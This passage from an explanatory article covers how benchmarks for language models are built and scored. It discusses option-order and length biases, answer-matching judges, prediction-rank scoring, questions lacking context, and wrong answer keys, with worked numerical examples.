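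They also compared two remedies. One estimates how strongly a model favours each letter and divides that preference out. It reduced the range from 16.7 points to 9.6, but just as many pairs still changed places. The other asks each question in the original order and in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. It reduced the range to 8.2 points and the share of unstable pairs to 10.6%, so it is the better choice for ranking models. Stable answers can still be wrong, though, since accuracy rose by 2.8 points while the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

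Much of the instability comes from not knowing the answer. Ok and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.95 between a model's accuracy and the share of questions on which it changed its answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions from the American law school admission test, where shuffling the options changed the result on 25–30% of items for small models and 0.5–6.2% for frontier models. But the small models' overall accuracy hardly moved, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For a laboratory, this kind of instability is mostly noise, and averaging scores over several option orders reduces it.

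Generators also tend to put the correct answer in certain positions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write multiple-choice questions. Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all used D too rarely. Telling the generator to balance the letters helped, though less with small models. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's correct answers are at B, and a tested model always chooses B on the half of the questions it can't answer. It will score 7.5 percentage points higher than a model that can answer the same questions but spreads its guesses evenly over the four options. A program can prevent this by shuffling the options after generation.

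### Length and other clues

Shuffling the options doesn't help if the correct one is usually the longest. Ting and colleagues told Gemini to make all four options about equally long, but one of the three sample questions in the main text of their paper breaks this rule. It asks why researchers calibrate certain simulations of galaxies, and the correct option has 17 words, while the next longest has 13. Three questions are too few to show how often this happened, but a program could easily have compared the option lengths in every question.

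Models use an option's length as a clue to whether it is correct. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that read both images and text. On one set of images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.5 points higher when the correct option was the longer one than when it was the shorter one. The gap was 15.5 points for GPT-4o and 43.2 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The effect may be smaller without images, but anyone can test for it. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) describes lengthening an option without adding useful information, for example by changing "Paris" to "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". If accuracy rises when the correct option is lengthened, the model is using length to choose its answers.

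An even simpler check is to choose the longest option every time and compare the score with chance. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) did this with 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, and the strategy scored 27.8%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% when it saw the options without the questions, so options of similar length can still contain clues. Many of the options were complete statements about the law, and a model with some legal knowledge may recognise the one that sounds real, which isn't the same as knowing the answer to the question.

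Options written by a model may contain more clues than those written by people. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to find the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU but 61% on the copy of MMLU that YourBench generated from source texts. These scores reflect the clues available to a model trained to find them, and an ordinary tested model may use fewer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the same model scored 41% after this training but 23% without it.

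### Open answers and the judge

Questions without options give none of these clues. The tested model gets only the question and writes an answer. A second model, the *judge*, then receives the question, the recorded answer and the new answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Chandak and colleagues call this *answer matching*. They contrast it with the more common practice of asking a judge whether an answer is right without showing it the key. Matching is usually easier, because the judge has to compare two statements instead of solving the problem. The difference was large on a set of mathematics problems for which a program could check the answers. They measured each judge's agreement with the program by Scott's π,

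π = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of identical verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 with the key but 0.72 without it. With the key, even Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.97, so a good judge doesn't have to be large. Multiple-choice grading of the same problems scored only 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked correct options for problems that it couldn't solve unaided.

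Chandak and colleagues had people grade ordinary-language answers from four models. Recent judge models agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. But this result covers only questions that the graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer. Filtering for such questions removed more than half of the original questions, since many relied on the options to show what kind of answer was wanted. A generator should therefore write open questions from the start. Majurski and Matuszek used separate prompts for open questions and found that this also made the questions more varied.

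Even a good judge makes mistakes, and these tend to bring models' scores closer together. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time then scores 0.95 × 60 + 0.10 × 40 = 61%, and one that is right 40% of the time scores 44%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17, but the order stays the same. The order can change if the judge is more lenient towards one model's writing style than another's.

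Some judges are far more lenient than this. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) compared four judges in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*. Gemma-2-2B gave much higher scores than the others and accepted every answer on some sets of questions. The researchers also tried to fool the judges with long answers, vague answers that mentioned several possibilities, and answers that contradicted themselves, but these generally lowered scores. Judges that had to answer yes or no were stricter and harder to fool than judges that could give partial credit.

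Yes-or-no grading works best when the reference answer is short. Majurski and Matuszek include a generated physics question that asks how a particle called a pion can carry the strong nuclear force without being observable. The reference answer is one long sentence that covers the particle's lifetime, the energy it borrows, and the conservation of energy and momentum. If a tested model explains only two of these three points correctly, reasonable judges could disagree about whether to mark its answer correct.

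Open-answer questions also ranked the models less like human-written tests did. When Majurski and Matuszek pooled questions from several generators, the Spearman correlation with the human test was 0.91 for multiple choice but only 0.61 for open answers. The correlation was lower for open answers with ten of the 13 individual generators. It fell from 0.89 to 0.48 for questions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.88 to 0.85 for those written by Gemma 3 27B. The pooled Pearson correlation was nearly the same in both formats, at 0.74 for multiple choice and 0.72 for open answers.

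This doesn't prove that multiple choice measures knowledge better. With only 13 models tested, a measured correlation of 0.61 means the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.1 to almost 0.9. Llama 4 Maverick also wrote wrong options for most of the human questions, so both multiple-choice tests rewarded skill at rejecting a model's wrong options as well as knowledge of the subject. Noise from the judge may have lowered the correlation for open answers, and so may overlong questions, which Majurski and Matuszek found to be a bigger problem in that format. Still, a laboratory shouldn't assume that open questions will reproduce a human ranking just because they look more realistic.

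Cost is a weak reason to avoid open-answer questions. Chandak and colleagues ran 17 models on both formats, and open answers cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. The models wrote longer replies to multiple-choice questions, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one.

### Sentence completion and prediction rank

Base models can take multiple-choice tests, but the score depends on how the researcher determines the model's answer. One method adds "The answer is" after the question and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Ting and colleagues point out that weaker models may give all four letters very low probabilities because they predict some other phrase instead. Another method compares the probabilities of each option's full text. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024)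 found that a model's answers can change with the method.

Sentence completion avoids this problem because continuing a text is exactly what a base model learned to do. Each item consists of a prompt and a *target*, the term that should come next. Sharma and colleagues told Claude to end its prompts with phrases such as "is known as an", so that the next token would belong to the term and not be an article. They then calculated a score from *prediction ranks*:

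1. Give the model the prompt and sort every token in its vocabulary by the probability of coming next. Record the position of the target's first token, where 1 is best.
2. If the target has more tokens, add the correct first token to the prompt, whatever the model predicted, and record the rank of the second. Continue in this way to the end of the target.
3. Average the ranks of the target's tokens.
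4. Sort the results for all the items in the domain, discard the lowest 20% and the highest 20%, and average the rest.

One item, from a textbook on deep learning, has a prompt that describes training several models on resampled versions of the same data. The target is "bootstrap aggregating". Suppose the target has two tokens, and a model ranks "bootstrap" ninth after the prompt and "aggregating" third after "bootstrap" is added. The item's rank is the average, (9 + 3) / 2 = 6. The second rank would mean little without the correct first token, because the model would be continuing a different phrase.

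Now suppose that the model's ranks on ten items, including this one, are

1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15, 40 and 2,000.

Trimming removes the two lowest and two highest values. The remaining six add up to 39, so the score is 39 / 6 = 6.5. The ordinary average is 208.1, almost entirely because of one item.

Trimming can also hide serious failures. If the last two ranks were 20,000 and 30,000, the score would still be 6.5. A model could do very badly on a topic that makes up 15% of the benchmark, and the trimmed score might barely reflect it. Reporting a separate score for each topic would reveal the gap.

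### Ranks, probabilities and several right answers

Sharma and colleagues also recorded the probability of each target but preferred ranks, particularly for comparing base models with chat models. Further training can make a model's token probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. Suppose a base model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second is correct. If chat training squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The correct token's probability has fallen by about a third, which looks like lost knowledge, but its rank is still 2.

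Using ranks doesn't remove every difference between the two kinds of model. A chat model is trained to reply to people, so it may predict a different continuation even if it has learned the term. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their results. A worse rank after chat training may therefore reflect a change in how the model responds as well as a loss of knowledge.

Like perplexity, ranks are hard to compare between model families that split words differently. Llama-2 splits "supervised" into "super" and "vised", while GPT-2 XL treats it as one token. Suppose GPT-2 XL ranks "supervised" 20th, and Llama-2 ranks "super" 20th and then "vised" first. Llama-2's average rank is 10.5 and GPT-2 XL's is 20, although they did equally well on the first token, the only difficult one. The base and chat versions of one model normally split words the same way, so comparing their ranks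 is safer.

Many prompts have more than one right completion. People usually call bootstrap aggregating "bagging", so a model with good domain knowledge may rank "bagging" first and "bootstrap" second. If the target is "bootstrap", a test that accepted only exact matches would give the model no credit, whereas prediction rank gives it a 2 instead of a 1 for that token. Sharma and colleagues argue that average ranks stay stable because a model with good knowledge of the field assigns high probabilities to all the suitable terms. This is plausible when there are two or three such terms. With ten equally good terms, even a perfect model could rank the target tenth, and the differences between models would partly reflect which synonyms were most common in their training data. The problem is worse when a prompt is too vague to point to any particular term.

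Prediction rank is most useful for following one model through training or comparing its base and chat versions. It is harder to interpret on its own, because a user can't work out from an average rank of 6.5 how often the model would answer correctly.

| Purpose | Format | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among chat models quickly | Multiple choice, with shuffled options and room to reason | Accuracy, averaged over several orders |
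| Estimate how often users will get a right answer | Open questions with short, unique answers | Share accepted by a judge that has the key, with a sample checked by people |
| Compare a base model with its chat version, or follow one model through training | Sentence completion | Trimmed mean rank, overall and by topic |
| Combine questions with different numbers of options | Multiple choice | Accuracy corrected for guessing |

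## Questions that lack the context needed to answer them

A generator writes each question with the source text in its prompt, but the tested model gets only the question. Expressions like "the game" or "this method" may be unclear without that text. Majurski and Matuszek give an example from SQuAD, a reading test written by people: "What day was the game played on?" The accompanying passage describes Super Bowl 50, the American football final of February 2016. Without the passage, even a model with extensive knowledge of football couldn't tell which game is meant.

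Missing context is easy to overlook because a checker who compares the question with its source finds the answer there. The tested model then loses marks for not having read a particular document, and its lower score looks like ignorance of the field.

### What goes missing

Some questions refer to the text they were written from. The textbook item about stainless steel, whose answer Majurski and Matuszek marked wrong, begins "Based on the descriptions provided". It asks about the protective films on that metal and on the Statue of Liberty, and then whether the text mentions that the films can repair themselves. According to the answer key, the text doesn't address self-repair. An expert on corrosion could describe both films but couldn't know whether the textbook mentions self-repair without reading it.

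A question that refers to its source can still be answerable without it. Of the 20 physics items that Majurski and Matuszek print, four refer to the source. One asks about a gas cylinder "described" elsewhere without giving its pressure or temperature, but the answer consists of formulas, so the values aren't needed. Another asks why lifting with the legs spares the back, "as illustrated in the example", and would work just as well without that phrase.

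Other questions ask for something that only one document contains. One generator was given a 2025 review about keeping test questions out of training data and produced a question asking for a possible direction for future research, "given the current limitations and proposed evaluation criteria". A researcher in the field could name many directions, but only someone who has read the review would know which criteria it proposed. The multiple-choice version can be answered mainly because three of the four options are clearly off topic.

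Figures taken from a source text can cause the same problem. One physics item starts from a renewable share of 2.4% in Germany's electricity in 2020 and asks what a target of 65% would imply. The recorded answer is that the share must grow about 27-fold. But the 2.4% comes from an incomplete table in the textbook, and the real share was above 40%. A model that knows the subject has to ignore what it knows to be marked correct. Some results from single studies are fair to ask about because everyone in the field has learned them, but this is usually not true of a figure from one table.

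A question can also leave out a name, time, place or definition. *YourBench* includes a question about how applicants will hear about "their scholarship application". It comes from the form for the 2025 George H. Nofer scholarship for law but doesn't name the scholarship. Most models would guess the answer, "by email", but only because most organisations use email. Another question is about how "Ali's actions during the robbery" changed the way his community saw him. It comes from a news story about a juice shop in Ypsilanti, Michigan, but gives no surname, town or date.

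Finally, a question may seem complete and still have several good answers. A mathematics item in the textbook benchmark asks for an equation whose only apparent solution is invalid. The key gives (x − 1)/(x − 1) = 2. The textbook supports this answer, but infinitely many other equations would also be correct, and a judge that compares replies with the key could mark all of them wrong.

### Completions with more than one good ending

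Sentence completion is especially prone to this last fault, since a few words of description often fit several terms. When Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write completion items from keywords, they asked for unambiguous prompts of 15 to 40 words. They print six of the results, and five are too short:

| Prompt | Recorded answer | Words in prompt | Other endings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
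| The decision-making component in reinforcement learning systems is termed an | actor | 10 | agent |
| The process of improving action-selection strategies through gradient ascent is known as | gradient optimization | 12 | policy optimization, policy gradient |
| The technique of updating policies using importance sampling is termed | importance sampling | 10 | off-policy learning |
| Methods that make AI decision-making processes interpretable are called | explainable methods | 9 | explainable AI, interpretability methods |
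| The process of revealing the reasoning behind AI outputs is called | reasoning explanation | 11 | explainability, explanation, interpretation |

The sixth prompt describes an agent in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It has exactly 15 words, but Claude copied it from an example in the instructions. The other two examples had only ten and nine words, and Claude apparently followed the examples instead of the rule. A program that counted words would have caught the problem immediately. Anyone who puts examples in a prompt should check them against the prompt's own rules.

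The context missing from the question is the particular term Claude had in mind. It can't be a hidden passage, because Claude had no source text here. "Reasoning explanation" isn't an established name for anything, and a model trained on many texts about the subject would probably predict "explainability" or "explanation". It would then rank "reasoning" low because it has learned the usual vocabulary.

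A weaker model may even do better on such an item. In three of the six, the prompt contains the first word of the answer ("gradient", "importance" and "reasoning"), and the third item in the table contains its entire answer. Language models tend to repeat words from the prompt, so a model can get a good rank on these items without knowing the term.

Six items out of about 1,000 are too few to show how common these problems are. But people usually print examples they consider good, so the rest are unlikely to be much better. The items that Sharma and colleagues took from a deep learning textbook tend to describe something more distinctive. One requires the name of the effect in which neighbouring gradients, the signals used to train a network, are correlated in shallow networks but not in deep ones. The standard term is "shattered gradients", and few others come to mind.

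### How often it happens

The largest count comes from astronomy. In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) started with 4,425 questions that Gemini had written from review articles. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to remove questions that depended on one paper's content, such as its numerical results or choice of method. This removed 579 questions (13.1%) and left 3,846. The 13.1% doesn't include questions that Claude revised because they referred to a paper unnecessarily.

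Gemini was prompted to write questions that make sense on their own, but about one in eight did not. Claude judged which questions failed, and a stricter or more lenient model would have removed a different number.

Majurski and Matuszek's review of 120 textbook items gives a figure that looks almost the same but means something else: 16 items, or 13.3%, lacked full support from the books. The support was uneven across subjects:

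| Subject | Items fully supported by the book, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Biology | 20 |
| Psychology | 19 |
| Computer science | 18 |
| Mathematics | 18 |
| Chemistry | 15 |
| Physics | 14 |

Most of these items, however, failed only because the generator had added correct information that was not in the passage. One chemistry item is about how rising temperature affects the melting of table salt, and it includes an equation that the passage lacks. Any chemist could answer it, so it is self-contained but not grounded in the passage. The scholarship question has the opposite problem, because its source supports the answer but nobody can tell which scholarship the question refers to.

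The reviewers' comments suggest a much lower rate of missing context, about 3–4% (three to five of 120 items). The reviewers blamed missing context for two faulty items in computer science and one in mathematics, and at least partly for two in chemistry. The true number may be somewhat higher, since they accepted some items that refer to the text. For example, they called the physics question about what assumption "the context" makes about air resistance "degenerate", but still counted it as correct and supported.

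Textbooks may also be safer sources than research papers. They mostly contain knowledge found in many other books, while a paper or review has its own results, definitions and recommendations. The two rates fit this explanation, but the generators, prompts and checkers also differed.

The 85% validity that *YourBench* reports doesn't show how many questions make sense without the source passage, because the annotators judged each question with the passage and a summary of the document in front of them. They had to decide whether someone could answer it from that material alone. The questions about the scholarship and about Ali are two of the three examples of valid questions that *YourBench* prints. The third names five nominees for US government posts and asks when the Senate will take its next step on them, which does make sense by itself. The annotators' rule also excluded questions that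 required outside knowledge, so a strict annotator would have rejected the good question about melting salt.

### Effect on scores and rankings

Suppose that a share u of the items lack necessary context, so that a model can only guess at them. If k is the model's accuracy on the sound items and g is its success rate when guessing, then

accuracy = (1 − u)k + ug.

If 13% of the questions lack the context needed to answer them, roughly the share that de Haan and colleagues removed, and models guess among four options on those, they get about 25% of them right. A model that gets 80% of the other questions right then scores 0.87 × 80 + 0.13 × 25 = 72.9% overall, and one that gets 60% right scores 55.5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17.4, but the order stays the same.

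A smaller gap is also harder to tell from noise. Precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, so 1,000 questions with this share of faulty items separate two models about as well as 760 sound ones (0.87² × 1,000 ≈ 760).

Missing context can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 78.8% on seven subjects of MMLU and 70.8% on the versions that *YourBench* generated, which the paper presents as more challenging. If the generated questions with enough context were exactly as hard as MMLU's, and the model guessed on the rest with 25% accuracy, the share lacking context would have to be (78.8 − 70.8) / (78.8 − 25) ≈ 0.15 to explain the drop. This doesn't show that 15% of the questions lacked context, but a user can't tell from the lower score alone whether the questions require more knowledge or more often omit necessary context.

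The order can change when models differ in how they do on the faulty items. Suppose model A gets 70% of the sound items right and model B gets 65%, but B has memorised the source documents and answers 85% of the faulty items correctly:

- A scores 0.87 × 70 + 0.13 × 25 = 64.2%.
- B scores 0.87 × 65 + 0.13 × 85 = 67.6%.

B now leads by more than three points, although it knows less about everything else. In general, B overtakes A when

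u(g_B − g_A) > (1 − u)(k_A − k_B).

With u = 0.13, B can make up a five-point deficit only if it scores at least 34 points higher than A on the faulty items. A two-point deficit requires an advantage of about 13 points.

Memorising the source doesn't help with every faulty item, because the model also has to identify which document the question comes from. The words "Statue of Liberty" and "stainless steel" might be enough to identify a passage in a chemistry textbook, but "the city" or "the second experiment" could refer to many documents.

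De Haan and colleagues had a particular reason to worry about memorisation. They wanted to test AstroSage-70B, their own model trained on astronomy papers, and kept the review articles behind the questions out of its training data, but they could not do the same for commercial models. On the cleaned benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 89.4% and AstroSage 89.0%, a difference of about 15 questions. If the 579 removed questions had stayed in and both models had guessed at them, chance alone would have closed or reversed that gap about one time in seven. A commercial model trained on the articles would have had a further advantage.

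A model can also lose marks by being cautious. If a question says "Based on the descriptions provided" but includes no descriptions, a chat model might reply that they are missing. This is the most sensible response, but it earns nothing, while a model that picks a letter at random is right a quarter of the time. If 13% of the items are like this, the cautious model scores 3.3 points lower on average than one that guesses on them.

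### Underspecified questions in human-written tests

People also write questions that lack context. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) searched four human-written tests for *underspecified* questions, whose meaning depends on information that the question doesn't give. The title of their paper, *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, is one such question from Natural Questions, a collection of searches people typed into Google. It doesn't specify the championship, the year or the meaning of "richest". GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which has played in the English division called the Championship, but the answer in the key is Manchester City.

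Huang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of missing context. A question can omit a necessary part ("what's the capital?") or use an ambiguous name, such as "the Giants", which could mean a football or a baseball team. It can leave the perspective open, such as by asking when a war broke out without specifying politically or militarily. It can also depend on an unstated standard, such as what makes a smartwatch "the best".

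The small model Qwen3-4B classified questions as clear or underspecified. It flagged as underspecified 15.9% of the questions sampled from TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. The figures for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, another multi-step test, fell between those two.

These rates are rough. Qwen3-4B's judgments matched existing labels on 71% of 855 questions and an expert's labels on 77% of another 150. Its error rate must vary from test to test, because it flagged less than 23% of TriviaQA questions in total. Some of the flagged questions are just difficult. One from FRAMES asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. Qwen3-4B's stated reason for flagging it was that historians disagree about what killed Franz Liszt's father.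 That casts doubt on the answer, but the question isn't missing any context that its author could easily have added.

A laboratory therefore can't assume that either human-written or generated tests have less missing context. For Majurski and Matuszek's comparison, Llama 4 Maverick rewrote the human questions in 11 of the 12 datasets, though only some of the questions lacked context.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much rewriting helps. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote the flagged questions, then answered the versions that the other had written. The researchers scored each reply by how many words it shared with the recorded answer:

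| Test | GPT-4o, before → after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 38.8 → 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 41.2 → 50.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 37.1 → 46.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 76.0 → 74.4 |

The gains are large except on TriviaQA, where quiz writers had already written most questions to be answerable. But the rewriting models could see the recorded answers, so Huang and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper bound. They checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a question can still hint strongly at its answer without using any of those words, for example by adding a date that rules out every other candidate.

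A rewriter that has the answer key can also hide a mistake in it. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride", but Felix Mendelssohn wrote the first and Richard Wagner wrote the second. The key accepts only Mendelssohn, and Gemini answered Wagner. If a rewriter drops "Here Comes the Bride", the key matches the new question, and nobody learns that the original was faulty. It is safer to look for wrong answers in the key before rewriting.

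### Finding and repairing the faults

A laboratory that generates its own benchmark could proceed as follows:

1. Tell the generator that an expert will see only the question, and give it the title and date of the source so that it can name them where necessary.
2. Search the finished questions for phrases such as "the text", "the study", "described" and "provided".
3. Give each question to a strong model that didn't write it, first without the source and then with it.
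4. Rewrite or delete the questions that fail, and repeat the third step for the rewritten ones.
5. Have an expert answer a random sample without seeing the source or the key.

Instructing the generator to avoid such questions helps, but it isn't enough. Majurski and Matuszek's prompt forbade phrases like "according to the document" and required that an expert be able to answer "without the context paragraph". *YourBench* used a similar prompt, yet both benchmarks still contain questions that break these rules. One reason may be that the prompts also encourage questions that depend on the context. Majurski and Matuszek's prompt asks for questions that test expert knowledge about the supplied context and encourage deep engagement with it, much like a reading comprehension test.

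A word search takes seconds but finds only questions that mention their source. It would catch "Based on the descriptions provided" but miss the question about the unnamed scholarship. It also flags harmless questions, like the one about the gas cylinder, so flagged questions should be checked rather than deleted automatically.

Testing each question first without the source and then with it can find the rest, provided that the source is really withheld the first time. Majurski and Matuszek had Llama 4 Maverick rate how clear each question would be to someone who couldn't see the passage, but they put the passage in Maverick's prompt. Maverick rated most questions as acceptably clear, but this is weak evidence that they were, because it had the passage in front of it, just as the generator did.

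The results of the two attempts suggest what to do next:

| Answer without the source | Answer with the source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The question stands alone, or the model has memorised the source |
| Wrong | Right | The question lacks context, or the model doesn't know the fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | The key is wrong or the question is confusing |
| Right | Wrong | The model guessed, or the source contradicts common knowledge |

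The second row needs the most care, because deleting every question in it would also remove the hardest legitimate ones. To separate those from faulty questions, the laboratory can prompt the model to list what other information is needed to settle on one answer. For a hard but sound question about DNA repair, the model should list only the fact being tested, while for a faulty one it should list missing details, such as which cell type or experiment the question means. Running several models also helps identify questions with more than one answer, because a question is too open if the models give different answers and an expert would accept two of them.

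Majurski and Matuszek suggest a similar approach for future work, in which a second model challenges each question while the generator is still writing the benchmark. They expect this to fix most of the items that failed because of missing information or poor grounding.

The laboratory can easily repair some questions by naming the Nofer scholarship in one and removing the reference to an example from the one about lifting. If several terms fit a completion, it can add a detail that excludes the others or accept all of them. A question that asks for one study's result can name the study, but it then tests recall of that study, so deleting the question is usually better. Deletion is also usually better for "reasoning explanation", because added context can't make it a standard term.

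The expert check shows how well the other steps have worked. The expert should write an answer, or say what is missing, before looking at the source. *YourBench*'s annotators saw the source first, so their verdicts can't be used to tell whether a question lacks context. A sample of 100 questions gives a rough estimate. If 13 lack context, the true rate is probably between 8% and 21%. If none do, it could still be as high as about 3%.

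### When added detail gives the answer away

A generator that makes its questions too clear can also make them too easy, as GPT-4.1-mini did. Nearly all of Majurski and Matuszek's generators wrote longer questions than people had, and the models being tested tended to score higher on questions from the generators that wrote the longest ones than on the human-written questions.

Two questions about a passage on antibiotics in livestock show how this can happen. In one, GPT-4.1-mini asked how the overuse of antibiotics, particularly in livestock, speeds up the development of resistant bacteria and what this means for global health. One wrong option is that use in livestock has no significant effect, another is that access to antibiotics prevents resistance, and the third is about limited use, not overuse. The wording of the question rules out all three, so a careful reader can find the answer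 without knowing any biology.

Llama 4 Maverick's question had 22 tokens instead of 37. It asked only for the main mechanism by which antibiotics in livestock lead to resistant bacteria in humans. All four options describe possible mechanisms, so a model needs some knowledge of the subject to choose "selective pressure". But the shorter question comes close to having too little context. Another option is that resistant bacteria pass from animals to people in food, and an expert could defend that answer too, since the question asks about bacteria in humans.

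The link between longer questions and easier ones is only a rough trend across 13 generators, which differ in many other ways. GPT-4.1-mini is such an outlier that it may account for a good part of the trend. Majurski and Matuszek found no similar trend for the length of the answer options. They suggest that extra detail in a question gives a model more to match against text it saw in training, but they didn't test this by adding detail to some questions and not to others.

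Huang and colleagues added detail to existing questions and scores rose, but their experiment can't show how much of the rise came from clearer questions and how much from hints. This matters when comparing small models. Majurski and Matuszek report that smaller models in particular did too well on overlong questions, so hints may narrow the gap between small and large models.

A simple way to keep the balance is to remove each added detail in turn and restore it only if the question then has more than one answer. Llama 4 Maverick rewrote the SQuAD question to ask on which specific date Super Bowl 50 took place at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California. The question needs the name of the game but not the stadium, city or state, because there was only one Super Bowl 50.

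## Removing wrong answers, easy questions and repeats

A question with a wrong answer in the key looks hard because even models that know the subject fail it. Developers should check the key before they sort questions by difficulty. Otherwise, when they select the questions that most models fail, they will also select those with wrong answers.

### Wrong answers in the key

Majurski and Matuszek found 111 of their 120 textbook items fully correct and called the remaining 7.5% the "noise floor" of their method. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could be from about 4% to 14%. Some of the nine faulty items lacked context, but at least one had a plain mistake. The question is what torque a person's muscles must supply to bend forward with their heels and back against a wall. Part of the recorded answer is that choosing the wall as the pivot removes this torque, but the choice of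 pivot doesn't change what the muscles have to do.

The stainless steel item is less clear-cut, because a chemist would accept the answer "chromium oxide", which the reviewers rejected. Checking an answer key against its source can therefore give a different error rate from checking it against chemistry, and the check against chemistry matters more for a test of knowledge.

Errors in the answer key matter most for the highest scores. If the key is wrong for 7.5% of the items, a model that answered every question correctly would score 92.5%. A model that scores 89% and is marked wrong on all the faulty items has an accuracy of 89 / 92.5 = 96.2% on the rest, so its real error rate is about 4%, not 11%. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match some of the wrong answers, either by luck or by making the same mistakes as the generator.

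Faulty items do less harm to comparisons between weaker models. Wrong answer keys shrink the gap between two models, as missing context does, so with 7.5% faulty items a laboratory needs about 17% more questions to detect the same difference. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* that faulty items don't affect the statistical significance of a ranking, but this is true only of a gap that someone has already measured.

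Human-written tests have similar error rates. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. Of the virology questions checked, 57% were faulty and a third had the wrong answer in the key. Many of these errors probably arose when people or programs copied questions from other sources. Some questions lost their correct option when the options were cut from five to four.

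Without the faulty virology questions, the scores of ten leading models rose from 55–60% to 86–93%. Gema and colleagues also point out that Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first, but the two ranks can't be compared directly, because 16th was its place on a longer leaderboard and first was its place among these ten models. Llama's lead over GPT-4o, 93% to 91%, is also a difference of a single question, since only 43 sound questions remained.

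An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit that uses a model to check multiple-choice questions against criteria inspired by education. The toolkit flagged at least two writing flaws in 64% of the MMLU questions it checked and in all of those from HellaSwag. Most of these questions must still have a usable answer, because models score highly on them. Four tests had some questions with at least two flaws and some with fewer, and on all four, models did worse on the more flawed questions.

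### Filtering by quotations and ratings

Checking a whole key by hand is slow, so most teams filter the questions automatically first. In *YourBench*, a program compares the generator's quotations with the source and gives each one a match score between 0 and 1, based on how many characters differ. For an item with N quotations,

citation score = (1/N) Σ match(quotation i, source),

and the program keeps only items that score above 0.85.

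This removes most items for which the generator invented its evidence. The threshold allows small copying errors, including some that change the meaning. If the generator copies a 50-character sentence and writes "increased" instead of "decreased", only two letters differ and the quotation still scores about 0.96. Averaging can hide a bad quotation too, since an exact one and one that scores 0.72 average 0.86. The program also can't check whether an accurate quotation supports the answer. YourBench's annotators rejected about 15% of the questions they judged, all of which had passed the filters.

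Gokdemir and colleagues at Argonne relied on a model's rating instead. GPT-4.1 wrote a question for each of 173,318 pieces of text. In response to a second prompt, a model then gave each question a single score from 1 to 10 for clarity, accuracy, the plausibility of the wrong options and educational value. The team set the threshold at 7, and fewer than one in ten questions passed.

Such heavy selection can change what a benchmark covers. Suppose half of the candidates are about DNA repair and half about dosimetry, and 15% of the first group pass but 5% of the second. The finished test is then 75% about DNA repair. This could easily happen, because dosimetry questions depend on numbers and formulas, which programs often garble when they convert a PDF to text. The Argonne collection contained 22,548 papers and abstracts, but only 16,680 questions remained after filtering, so at least a quarter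 of the documents have no question in the final test.

The effect on difficulty is harder to predict. GPT-4.1 may give higher ratings to questions about familiar facts, in which case the filter would remove the obscure ones that separate a specialised model from a general one. A laboratory can check for this by giving its models 200 accepted and 200 rejected questions and comparing the scores and topics. An expert should also look at the rejected questions, since a low score on them could mean that the filter was right to reject them.

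### Why a model's approval is weak evidence

In their main experiment, Majurski and Matuszek had Llama 4 Maverick rate the correctness of the generated answers. The average was above 9.5 out of 10 for all but the smallest generators. People later found the nine faulty items in a different set of questions, so the results don't contradict each other. But a user can't tell from an average rating how many answers are wrong.

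Yuan and colleagues compared verdicts from Alibaba's Qwen-Plus with their own on 80 questions from BenchMaker, their system for generating benchmarks. They found six faulty questions, three with a wrong answer in the key and three with no correct option. Qwen-Plus flagged five questions, only three of which were among the six. Its verdicts matched theirs on 75 of the 80 questions, but it missed half of the faulty ones. Deleting the five flagged questions would have lowered the error rate only from 7.5% to 4%.

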